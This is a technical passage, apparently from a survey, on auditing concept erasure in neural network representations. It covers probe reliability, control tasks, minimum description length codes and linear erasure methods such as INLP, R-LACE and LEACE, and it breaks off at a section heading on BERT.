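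Unlike mutual information, usable information comes with a finite-sample guarantee in both directions. Let Î_V be its value on N samples, using the predictors in V that fit those samples best. If all the log-probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities, which measures how well they can match N random plus and minus signs. An upper bound is possible here because a restricted family contains a limited number of effectively different predictors, and we can test them all at once on a large enough sample.

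The bound is often too loose to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues calculate it for linear regression with Gaussian errors. If the representations have length at most 1 and the label is −1 or +1, the usable information can't exceed 0.5 nats, but with 10,000 samples the margin at 95% confidence is 0.35 nats. Reducing the margin to 0.01 nats would take about 12 million samples. When there are fewer samples than coordinates, a linear probe with no limit on its weights can usually fit any labels, and the bound then provides no guarantee.

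The guarantee also assumes that the auditor has found the best-fitting predictor in the family. This is realistic for logistic regression, because its loss has no false minimum where training could get stuck, but there is no similar assurance for neural networks.

### An encrypted label

If a label is encrypted, a probe can score far below what the information in the representation would allow. Suppose each representation contains a random 128-bit number r and one extra bit c. A pseudorandom function with secret key k maps r to a bit F_k(r). The bit c is the label when F_k(r) is 0 and the opposite of the label when F_k(r) is 1.

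Anyone with the key can compute the label from x without error, so the mutual information is one bit. To anyone without the key, F_k(r) looks like a fresh coin toss, and so does c. A linear probe, a neural network and a kernel machine will all score about 50%, whether the auditor gives them ten thousand examples or a billion, because doing noticeably better would mean breaking the cipher.

The usable information depends on the family of classifiers. For linear classifiers it is practically zero. For a family of moderately large neural networks it is one bit, because the family includes a network with the key built into its weights. The finite-sample guarantee still holds, but it refers to the best-fitting predictor in the family, and no known training method would find that network.

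Decrypting the representation makes the label easy to predict, even for a linear probe. Processing can therefore increase usable information, though it can never increase mutual information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues make the same point with RSA, a standard cipher, and argue that neural networks normally do this, since each layer can make a property easier to read than it was in the raw input. If a network's later layers decrypted the label, its published weights would contain the key. Someone who downloaded the model could then read the label, even though every probe at the earlier layer had failed to find it.

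### Probes that miss what is there

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cipher, but it can easily produce representations that defeat one probe. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained an encoder, a network that converts text to a vector, to help predict the sentiment of tweets. At the same time, they trained an adversary, a neural probe with one hidden layer, to predict the tweet author's race from the vector, and trained the encoder to make the adversary fail. The race labels were estimated from dialect and location, and the data were balanced so that guessing would score 50%.

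After 50 passes through the data, the adversary scored 49.0%, which looked like complete removal. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It scored 56.0%, and the same experiment on new tweets gave 59.7%. Without an adversary, the score had been 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed some of the information but far from all of it. When the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, a new classifier identified race correctly 63.1% of the time.

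The adversary probably failed because the encoder kept changing at every step to defeat it, while the new classifier could study a fixed encoder for as long as it needed. New classifiers also recovered the attributes from the encoder's own training data, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap. Larger adversaries helped on some tasks and not on others, and no setting stopped the leakage completely. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the model could no longer learn the main task.

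Deleting what a probe finds can lead to the same mistake, because the rest of the representation may contain a copy. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained linear probes on small sequence models that tracked quantities such as the depth of nested brackets, then deleted each probe's direction from the activations. In 58 of 60 runs, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

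In both studies, training a new probe of the same kind was enough to expose the leak. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), reports a case in its appendix where this failed. After erasure with a simplified version of their method, Obliviator, that used a single deep encoder, new neural probes with two hidden layers stayed at chance, but an RBF kernel machine recovered the sensitive attribute about 80% of the time.

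They then re-expressed the representation through a set of kernel functions, which also reduced its number of dimensions, and trained the neural probes again. This time the probes roughly matched the kernel machine. Re-expressing a representation can't add information about the attribute, so the original must already have contained it. Akbari and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to "training difficulty rather than successful erasure". The experiment doesn't entirely isolate that cause, because the kernel functions also did some computation that a small network might have been unable to do. An auditor who had used only neural probes on the original representation would have passed it even though it leaked the attribute badly.

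An experiment in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) better isolates the effect of training. It used activations from the language model Qwen2.5-7B on toxic and non-toxic prompts. An existing method called MiMiC shifted and rescaled the activations to give the two groups the same mean and covariance. New probes then identified toxic prompts 71.3% of the time. After the researchers reversed this transformation exactly, new probes scored 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unmodified activations.

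The inverse only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, which the first layer of a neural probe can also do. The best possible neural probe would therefore have scored the same before and after, so the 13.6-point difference must come from the training procedure, including its penalty on large weights.

Akbari and colleagues suggest also checking the probe's training accuracy. If a flexible probe can't fit even its training examples, the groups probably overlap in the representation. But training accuracy is also low when gradient descent fails to train the probe, a problem Akbari and colleagues had found themselves, so this check can't distinguish that failure from erasure.

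### Probes that succeed for other reasons

A high score can come from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang measured this with control tasks. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its representation in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

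| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. The large neural probe did almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the usual way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably increase selectivity. Making the hidden layer much smaller did. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

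*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that random tags don't guarantee that the representation is uninformative about the control task. The representation identifies the word, and the word determines the tag, so a control score partly reflects the representation. The paper's own probe, which works through prompts, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe learned little by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) addresses the problem differently, by including in the score how hard the probe is to learn.

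For a removal audit, memorisation matters mainly when the same items appear in training and testing. A probe could learn in training that prompts naming a certain virus are labelled hazardous, then recognise the name in the test prompts. That would show only that the activations encode which virus is named. The probe can't do this if the test prompts share no virus names with the training prompts. Similarly, in Hewitt and Liang's design, a probe can only guess the random tag of a word that never appeared in training.

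Researchers still use control tasks on current models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends selectivity as the check on high probe accuracy. A good control reproduces the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. The real probes outperformed the controls in all 50 cases.

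Conditional probing also controls for information already in the prompt. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline B, such as simple word vectors, and another on B together with the representation X, then subtract the first score from the second. The difference estimates how much usable information X adds to B. An auditor could set B to a reference model's activations on the same prompts.

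This is possible even though no valid test of conditional independence has any power without assumptions, because usable information is a weaker notion. A positive difference may mean only that X contains information already in B, in a form the probe can read more easily. In the encryption example, a decrypted copy of the representation would add one bit of usable information for a linear probe but no mutual information.

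### Correlated features

Attributes correlated with the concept can also raise a probe's score. If profession matches gender in 80% of a set of biographies, a probe that reads only profession will score 80% on gender. That score correctly shows that the representation is not independent of gender, but it is a false positive if taken as evidence that the network represents gender separately from profession. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this ambiguity by balancing race within each sentiment class, so that sentiment alone would predict race no better than chance.

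Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for gender can use profession even when a separate gender feature already gives perfect accuracy. They consider linear probes trained to maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Training with cross-entropy loss approaches the same solution if it continues long enough on data that a flat boundary can separate.

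In a small example, the first coordinate represents profession and the second gender, positive for women and negative for men. Four kinds of biography are equally common: (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3). A probe for gender that uses only the second coordinate classifies them all correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two coordinates is also always correct, but with a margin of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favors the sum, in which profession counts as much as gender. The sum has a larger margin because profession and gender have the same sign in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the examples nearest the first probe's boundary, which determine its margin.

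Suppose a developer now tries to remove gender by deleting the direction that the probe found, which leaves only the difference between the coordinates. The biographies (1, 1) and (−1, −1) become identical, so their professions are lost. The other two remain far apart, so anyone can still read their gender. The deletion has destroyed half of the useful information and left half of the gender information. A second round of deletion would remove all the remaining information.

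Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for iterative nullspace projection, a method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the direction the probe uses. They also prove that adversarial training can produce an encoder that keeps the concept rather than one that removes it, even though a probe scores the same on both.

The experiments don't rely on the proofs' assumption that the concept and the main task occupy separate coordinates. They used three real datasets and one synthetic one, and started from classifiers that had never relied on the concept, so a good removal method should have left them unchanged. On MultiNLI, where the task is to detect contradictions between sentences and the concept is the presence of words such as "never", repeated projection reduced the classifier to chance accuracy whenever task and concept were correlated. On two Twitter datasets,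 accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early could make things worse, because on the synthetic data the classifier at one point depended on the concept more than it had before the removal began.

They recommend two checks. A removal method shouldn't make a clean classifier start using the concept. The auditor should also measure accuracy on the minority group, meaning the examples where the usual correlation is reversed, and compute

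spuriousness = |1 − (the classifier's minority accuracy / a clean classifier's minority accuracy)|

If a classifier scores 60% on this group and a clean one scores 80%, the first has a spuriousness of 0.25. Spuriousness measures whether a classifier uses the concept. A representation can contain information that its classifier ignores, so a spuriousness of zero doesn't show that the concept has been removed.

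### What a score at chance supports

Suppose a probe scores exactly 50% on 2,000 test items with balanced labels. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed accuracy is likely to be from the probe's true accuracy:

P(|observed − true| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2Nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% with N = 2,000 gives t = √(ln 40 / 4,000), or about 0.03. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that this probe's true accuracy is between 47% and 53%. The result holds for any probe and any distribution, provided she chose the probe before looking at the test items and the items are independent draws. Twenty prompts adapted from one textbook page wouldn't count as twenty independent items.

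Trying more probes reduces precision only a little. The auditor divides the 5% chance of error among the probes, and the margin grows from 3.0 points for one probe to 3.9 for ten and 5.1 for a thousand. With 200,000 test items, the margin for a single probe would be only 0.3 points.

This evidence applies only to the probes she has trained, and a larger test set would only make her more certain about those same probes. With the encrypted label, the interval from 47% to 53% would be correct for every probe she tried, but someone with the key would score 100%.

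### A suite of probes

The best an auditor can do with probes alone is to try many kinds and train them well. Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy from ten runs: three neural probes with different random starting weights and seven kernel machines with different settings. Simai and colleagues tested their own eraser, an autoencoder trained with a penalty for dependence on the concept, in a similar way. Their main results use a neural probe with five hidden layers. They then tested the erased representations with three other kinds of probe, training each several times or with several settings.

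The test data were Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies from which the eraser removed gender, and two sets of tweets from which it removed race. The table gives the accuracy of each probe on the erased attribute.

| Probe | Bias in Bios | DIAL-Mention | DIAL-Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rate | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural, 4 layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| RBF kernel machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
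| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

The probes scored between 0.6 and 3.1 points above the majority rate on Bias in Bios, and the best probe scored about 7 points above it on DIAL-Mention. Simai and colleagues conclude that their main findings don't depend on the kind of probe, but the differences between probes matter for an audit. Nearest neighbours, the simplest of the three, scored highest on two datasets and lowest on the third. An auditor using only the four-layer network on DIAL-Mention would have reported a leak of under 3 points instead of about 7.

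In the DIAL-Sentiment results, the erased representation was still related to race, even though no probe's accuracy was more than a point above the majority rate. The researchers found this with a permutation test, which compares the dependence between representation and label with its value for shuffled labels. They ran the test on 20 separate subsamples at a 5% false-alarm rate, so about one false alarm was expected. It never detected dependence with 1,000 examples per subsample, but it did in 10 of the 20 subsamples with 5,000. Probe accuracy may not have reflected this partly because the labels are not equally common, so a small shift in probability seldom changes the best guess.

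Reporting the maximum score over several probes protects against a single badly trained one, but that score may be high partly by chance. To reduce this bias, the auditor can choose the strongest probe on one set of held-out data and score it on another. The same precaution applies when choosing among erasers trained with different random seeds. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration of their eraser with five seeds and reported the one with the best balance of usefulness and leakage. A developer may reasonably publish the best of five models, but if they use the same data to select the model and measure its leakage, the reported leakage will tend to be too low.

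A suite of probes also needs a positive control, a case where the information is known to be present. The unedited representation is too easy a test. Before erasure, probes recover gender from Bias in Bios with about 99% accuracy, so a probe could pass that control and still miss information that a deep encoder represents in a more complicated way.

As a harder control, the auditor could plant an artificial label in the erased activations. For example, she could change the signs of some coordinates so that the product of two signs matches a random label for 60% of the prompts. A classifier that multiplied those two signs would then score 60%. If her probes stay at 50%, their failure to find gender is no evidence against a leak of that size and form. If they reach 60%, they can find one kind of hidden signal, though a real leak may take another form.

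## Measuring description length

A probe can reach the same accuracy on two representations but need a hundred times as many labelled examples for one of them. Final accuracy doesn't reflect that difference, which matters to an auditor estimating how hard an attacker would have to work. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov therefore score a representation by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations.

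### Alice, Bob and the cost of a probe

Alice has n representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. If both already held the same probe p, Alice could send the labels in

−Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | xᵢ) bits

which is the probe's total cross-entropy loss. A label costs 0.014 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 99%, one bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. With no probe at all, Alice can send K equally common labels in n log₂ K bits, called the trivial length below. On average, she can't save more per label than the mutual information between representation and label.

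But Bob doesn't have the probe, because Alice learned it from labels he has never seen. The total description length must include the bits needed to get the probe to him, which Alice can do in two ways.

With the variational code, Alice sends the probe itself. If the probe has m weights θ, and she and the receiver have agreed on a prior distribution α over weights, sending all the weights, each to precision r, takes −log₂(α(θ) rᵐ) bits. This is very wasteful for a neural network. The probe in the experiment below has about two million weights, which would take 66 million bits at the usual 32 bits each, while sending the labels without any probe takes only about 5 million.

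Most weights don't need to be that exact. So Alice chooses a distribution β over weights, narrow for those that matter and wide for the rest, and sends a random draw from it. She can use the randomness in the draw to carry other data, which earns back −log₂ β(θ) bits (the "bits-back" argument). The net cost of the probe is then the average of log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ), known as the KL divergence from α to β, and the total is

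L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + the average over β of −Σ log₂ p_θ(zᵢ | xᵢ)

Training adjusts β to minimise this sum. A weight whose distribution stays equal to the prior adds nothing to the sum, so the method also prunes the probe.

With the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first block of n₁ labels at the trivial rate, and then both of them train the same probe on that block, with the same random seed. She uses this probe to send the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

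L_online = n₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ pⱼ(labels in block j + 1 | their representations)

where pⱼ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to j. Each probe has to predict labels it hasn't seen, so a representation from which it learns quickly gets a shorter code. This version is easier to implement, since it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a probe predicts 1,000 balanced binary labels, whose trivial length is 1,000 bits, from each of two representations, A and B. The probe ends up equally good on both but learns sooner on B.

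| Block | Bits per label, A | Total, A | Bits per label, B | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 100 labels | 1.00 | 100 | 0.80 | 80 |
| 200 labels | 0.95 | 190 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 600 labels | 0.80 | 480 | 0.80 | 480 |
| All | | 870 | | 820 |

A loss of 0.80 bits corresponds to about 76% accuracy if the probe is equally sure of every label, so an auditor who looked only at final accuracy would score A and B the same. If Bob had the final probe from the start, sending all 1,000 labels would take 800 bits. The remaining 70 bits for A and 20 bits for B are needed because the probe has to be learned.

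### The ELMo experiment

Voita and Titov tried both codes on the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, in which each word has a random tag. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and took ELMo representations as input. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word without its context.

| Layer | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, part of speech (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
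|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones, because a word's part of speech can depend on context while its random tag is fixed. But memorising the random tags takes many examples, which makes their code longer. The variational code is also longer for the random tags (267 kilobits against 163), and its pruning left hidden layers of 214 and 137 units for them, compared with 33 and 49 for parts of speech.

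Description length was also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy ranked the random tags above the real ones in eight of ten probe designs, while description length never did. Changing the random seed swapped the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 but not their ranking by description length.

In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced the weights above layer 0 with random ones and probed for part of speech on a larger dataset. The online code for layer 1 grew from 192 to 294 kilobits but was still 38.5 times shorter than the uniform code, so the word embeddings and an untrained network provided most of the compression. An auditor who finds a short code for "hazardous" prompts should therefore compare it with the code for a reference model before attributing it to the training data.

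### What short and long codes prove

A short code is unusually strong evidence of a leak. Suppose the labels are independent fair coin tosses, unrelated to the representations. Then all 2ⁿ label sequences are equally likely, and no code can shorten more than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them by k bits or more. So the chance of saving at least k bits by luck is at most 2⁻ᵏ, whatever the probe and however many dimensions the representation has. For a saving of ten bits out of 1,000, that chance is below one in a thousand, and for A's saving of 130 bits it is at most 2⁻¹³⁰. Correcting for trying many probes takes few extra bits, because Alice only has to tell Bob which one she used. Choosing among 1,000 probes adds ten bits.

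A long code is much weaker evidence. It shows that the label is harder for this probe to learn from this much data, and if the code is close to the trivial length, that the probe found no regularity. The label encrypted with a 128-bit key is again a counterexample. With any known training method, the online code for 10,000 such labels would be about 10,000 bits long. But if Alice knew the key, she could send its 128 bits and a short description of the cipher, and the receiver could recover the labels without any more bits. Any code that an auditor computes gives only an upper limit on the shortest possible description, so the auditor doesn't learn the minimum, despite the method's name.

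Even when a longer code reflects greater difficulty for the probe, an attacker may be able to overcome that difficulty easily. For example, shrinking the gender coordinate can lengthen the code, but an attacker who knows about the edit can undo it.

The online code can also be longer than the trivial length. A flexible probe trained on 100 examples may fit them perfectly and then make confident mistakes on the next block, each adding 6.6 bits or more to the code. This extra length comes from overfitting, so an auditor shouldn't count it as especially thorough erasure.

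### Description length in erasure studies

Few erasure studies report description length, and in those that do, it mostly agrees with probe accuracy. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) reports both for its eraser, FaRM, which trains a network to spread out representations that share a label by maximising the number of bits needed to describe them to a fixed precision. These bits describe the representations, not the labels as in the codes above. On GloVe word embeddings, a neural probe's accuracy on gender was 100% before erasure, 86.3% after iterative nullspace projection and 53.9% after FaRM. The description lengths were 0.1, 8.6 and 24.6, so both measures rank the three sets of embeddings in the same order by how hard gender is to recover. The paper doesn't report the trivial length, so it's unclear how close 24.6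 is to no compression.

The two measures disagree in some comparisons between FaRM and AdS, an earlier adversarial method. The table gives the probe's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) in points above the majority baseline. Lower F1 and longer codes both suggest better erasure.

| Data and attribute | F1, AdS | F1, FaRM | Code, AdS | Code, FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL tweets (sentiment task), race | 5.2 | 0.2 | 290.6 | 296.5 |
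| PAN16 tweets, gender | 4.9 | 0.0 | 313.9 | 312.4 |
| PAN16 tweets, age | 1.1 | 0.0 | 315.1 | 312.6 |
| Biographies, gender | 3.1 | 7.4 | 449.5 | 460.3 |

On PAN16, FaRM does better by F1 score and AdS does better by code length, while on the biographies the reverse is true. This disagreement matters little, because the codes differ by less than 3% in each case. FaRM's PAN16 codes for age and gender are almost identical, and its probes did no better than the baseline, so the trivial length there is probably about 312. If so, the AdS codes are slightly longer than trivial because the probes made confident mistakes, and the F1 score is the better guide.

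KRaM, a later eraser from the same line of work, reduced the accuracy of gender probes on GloVe to 52.6%. However, *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) reports no description lengths in its main results, so there is no second measure to compare with the probe accuracy.

Description length has been more useful for challenging conclusions drawn from a model's behaviour. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to predict that it does when the second sentence reuses the words of the first. Debiasing methods train a weak model to learn this shortcut, then focus the main model's training on examples where the shortcut fails. With one of these methods, accuracy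 on sentences designed to defeat the shortcut rose from 38.9% to 74.0%, as it might if the bias had been removed, but word overlap became easier to extract from the representations. When a linear probe predicted overlap, compression (the uniform codelength divided by the online one) rose from 3.2 to 4.9. All eight debiased models had higher compression than the model trained without debiasing. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found the same pattern on three datasets for every method it tested except its own.

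Ordinary probing would have given the same warning, since the probe's accuracy also rose, from 88.8% to 93.0%. The compression figures are probably too high. A network with random weights scored about 1.4 on these balanced binary labels, or 0.71 bits per label, although the probe was right only 56% to 65% of the time. The likely cause is a mix-up of units, since dividing a uniform code in bits by an online code in nats would give a useless probe a score of 1.44. Correcting this would lower the figures from 3.2 and 4.9 to 2.2 and 3.4 without changing the ranking.

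Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, checked whether the bias could come back. They fine-tuned a language model to predict professions from biographies and measured the correlation between the model's gender gap in each profession and the share of women in that profession. Dropping training examples to equalize the numbers of men and women in each profession cut this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but compression of gender fell only from 4.12 to 3.57. When they froze the network and retrained just its final layer on the original data, the correlation returned to 0.70.

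So the code correctly showed that the fix was superficial, but it predicted less well how much bias would come back. Deleting names and gendered words from the training data reduced compression to 1.70, far lower than balancing did, yet the correlation after retraining was 0.71, practically the same as with balancing. The main results don't include the probe's accuracy, so it isn't clear that the code was needed to see the problem. Description length didn't reverse a probe's result on whether the information was still there in any of these studies.

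### Dependence on the size of the dataset

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that description length depends on how many labels Alice sends. In their parity example, each representation is a string of d random bits, and the label records whether the number of ones in a secret subset of positions is odd. New labels look random to a learner until it has seen about d examples. It can then find the subset by solving a set of linear equations and predict every later label.

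With d = 1,000, an auditor with 500 labels would measure 500 bits, the trivial length, and might conclude that the concept was gone. With 10,000 labels, she would measure only about 1,000 bits and see that the representation determines the label completely, but only if she used a learner that solves equations. Gradient descent is known to be bad at learning parity, so a neural probe would probably miss the leak with either number of labels.

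The problem also occurs in real data. On the ELMo part-of-speech task, Whitney and colleagues found that layer 0 had a shorter code than layer 1 with 461 examples (885 nats against 1,009), but a much longer one with 474,838 examples (92,403 nats against 52,649).

Dividing by the number of labels doesn't help. If A and B stayed at 0.80 bits per label up to 100,000 labels, their codes would be 80,070 and 80,020 bits, and the difference in how easily the probe learned would vanish into the total. Whitney and colleagues instead fix a target loss τ and count only the excess above it:

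surplus description length = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − τ)

where L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples, and the sum runs over an unlimited supply of data. With τ = 0.80 bits, the surplus is 70 bits for A and 20 for B, and more data doesn't change either figure. If the target is 0.50 bits, which neither probe reaches, the method reports only that the surplus is more than 370 and 320 bits so far. In the ELMo task, with a target of 0.1 nats, 461 examples gave only lower limits for every layer. The full dataset gave 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, while layer 0 still hadn't reached the target.

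This fixes comparisons between representations, but it can't certify removal. For a fully erased concept, the surplus is infinite for any target below the trivial loss, and no finite dataset can show that. Suppose 10,000 balanced labels take one bit each to encode and the target is 0.99 bits per label. The auditor can report that this probe's surplus exceeds 100 bits, but not whether it is 101 bits or infinite, and another probe might have a far smaller surplus.

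The target is also a nuisance to choose, since nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace it with the final model's loss on fresh data, L_test:

excess description length = L_online − n × L_test

This method needs only the training log and a test set. It was designed for fine-tuning whole models, where the online code is close to a relearning curve. Its purpose is to distinguish drawing out a latent ability from teaching a new one. In the example, it again gives 70 bits for A and 20 bits for B.

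A low value is ambiguous as evidence of removal, though. Random labels score near zero because the model learns nothing from them that helps on new data. But a representation from which the model can predict the label after ten examples scores only about ten bits, because the model had little left to learn. An auditor who uses this measure also has to report the final test loss, which is one bit per label in the first case and almost zero in the second.

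## Theorems about linear erasure

The results of probes and codes depend on which readers the auditor trained. Linear readers are an exception, because a theorem gives the exact conditions under which all of them fail, and a short formula edits a representation to meet those conditions.

### From repeated projection to a single direction

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method whose side effects Kumar and colleagues later analysed. Each round trains a linear classifier with weights w and applies

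x ← x − w (w · x) / (w · w)

to every representation x, and the rounds continue until new classifiers do no better than the majority rate. On GloVe word vectors, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words from 100% to 49.3%. A neural probe with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%.

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) treated erasure as a game instead. One player picks the linear predictor with the lowest loss, and the other deletes k directions to make that lowest loss as high as possible. Their method, R-LACE, solves the game approximately. They tested it on biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, using representations from BERT, an early language model, that they had compressed to 300 coordinates.

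| Erasure | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 98.98% | 79.09% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.21% | 71.94% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.48% | 78.86% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.52% of the time, so deleting one well-chosen direction achieved what INLP did by deleting a third of the space. INLP deletes the direction a classifier uses, which depends on how the features vary together. For squared-error regression, the paper proves that the right direction to delete is the covariance between the representation and the label. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) reached a similar answer for classification in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They deleted the direction of the difference between the two groups' average vectors, and this single projection hid gender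 about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

### When every linear predictor fails

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why this works. A linear predictor gives each input a score b + w · x. A loss is convex if its value at the average of two scores is never more than the average of its values at those scores, which is true of cross-entropy and squared error. X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant. They prove that three conditions are equivalent:

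1. X linearly guards Z.
2. The mean of X is the same in every class.
3. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.

The proof is short for a binary concept. Let p be the share of inputs with Z = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the two class means. Then

Cov(X, Z) = E[XZ] − E[X]E[Z] = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Since p is neither 0 nor 1, the covariance is zero exactly when the means are equal, so the second and third conditions are equivalent.

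Next, suppose the class means are equal and take any linear predictor. The loss is convex, so the predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. Because the predictor is linear, that average score is its score at the class mean, which is the same for both classes. A constant predictor that always outputs this score therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

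For the converse, suppose no linear predictor beats the best constant under cross-entropy. The best constant gives Z = 1 the probability p. If we start there and let the weights w move away from zero, the slope of the expected loss is

E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z)

If the covariance weren't zero, moving w slightly in the direction of the covariance would lower the loss, contradicting the assumption. The same argument works for a concept with more classes, using one yes-or-no label per class.

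### The smallest sufficient edit

An affine edit r(x) = Ax + b changes the representation's covariance with Z from Cov(X, Z) to A Cov(X, Z), so it guards Z exactly when A Cov(X, Z) = 0. For a binary concept, Cov(X, Z) is a single vector, which is why R-LACE needed to delete only one direction. For a concept with k classes, an edit needs to delete at most k − 1 directions.

Many edits meet this condition, including one that replaces every representation with the same vector. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit that meets it with the smallest average squared change to X. It has three steps:

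1. Subtract the mean and whiten the result, which means multiplying by a matrix W that makes the coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1.
2. Project onto the directions in which the whitened vector has covariance with Z.
3. Undo the whitening, and subtract the result from the original vector.

As a formula, with P for the projection in the second step,

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ P W (x − E[X])

(A pseudoinverse replaces W⁻¹ if some directions have no variance.) For a binary concept with mean difference m = μ₁ − μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

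r(x) = x − m × [m · Σ⁻¹(x − E[X])] / [m · Σ⁻¹m]

The number multiplying m is, up to scale, the best linear prediction of the label from x. LEACE thus moves each point parallel to the line between the class means, by an amount proportional to this prediction.

We can see why no affine edit changes the data less by looking at one coordinate of X. Its replacement must be a linear combination of the coordinates that is uncorrelated with Z, and we want the closest one in mean square. If we treat random variables as vectors and covariance as their dot product, the closest one is a perpendicular projection. Whitening turns this into an ordinary perpendicular projection of the coefficients. Because the argument applies to each coordinate separately, the same edit is optimal however we weight the coordinates.

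LEACE also avoids the damage that INLP did in Kumar and colleagues' example. The four kinds of biography were (1, 1) and (−1, 3) for women and (−1, −1) and (1, −3) for men, with profession as the first coordinate. The class means are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so LEACE moves points only along the second coordinate. The formula gives r(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, −x₁), which keeps profession intact and removes gender completely. Setting the second coordinate to zero would also do this, but the average squared change would be 5. With LEACE it is 4, because LEACE keeps the part of the second coordinate that can be predicted from profession.

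Developers who steer language models often delete the component of the activations along a "steering vector", the difference between average activations with and without a concept. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that this is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero and are white. For other activations, deleting this component still guards the concept linearly, but usually changes the activations more than necessary.

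### Removing gender from BERT

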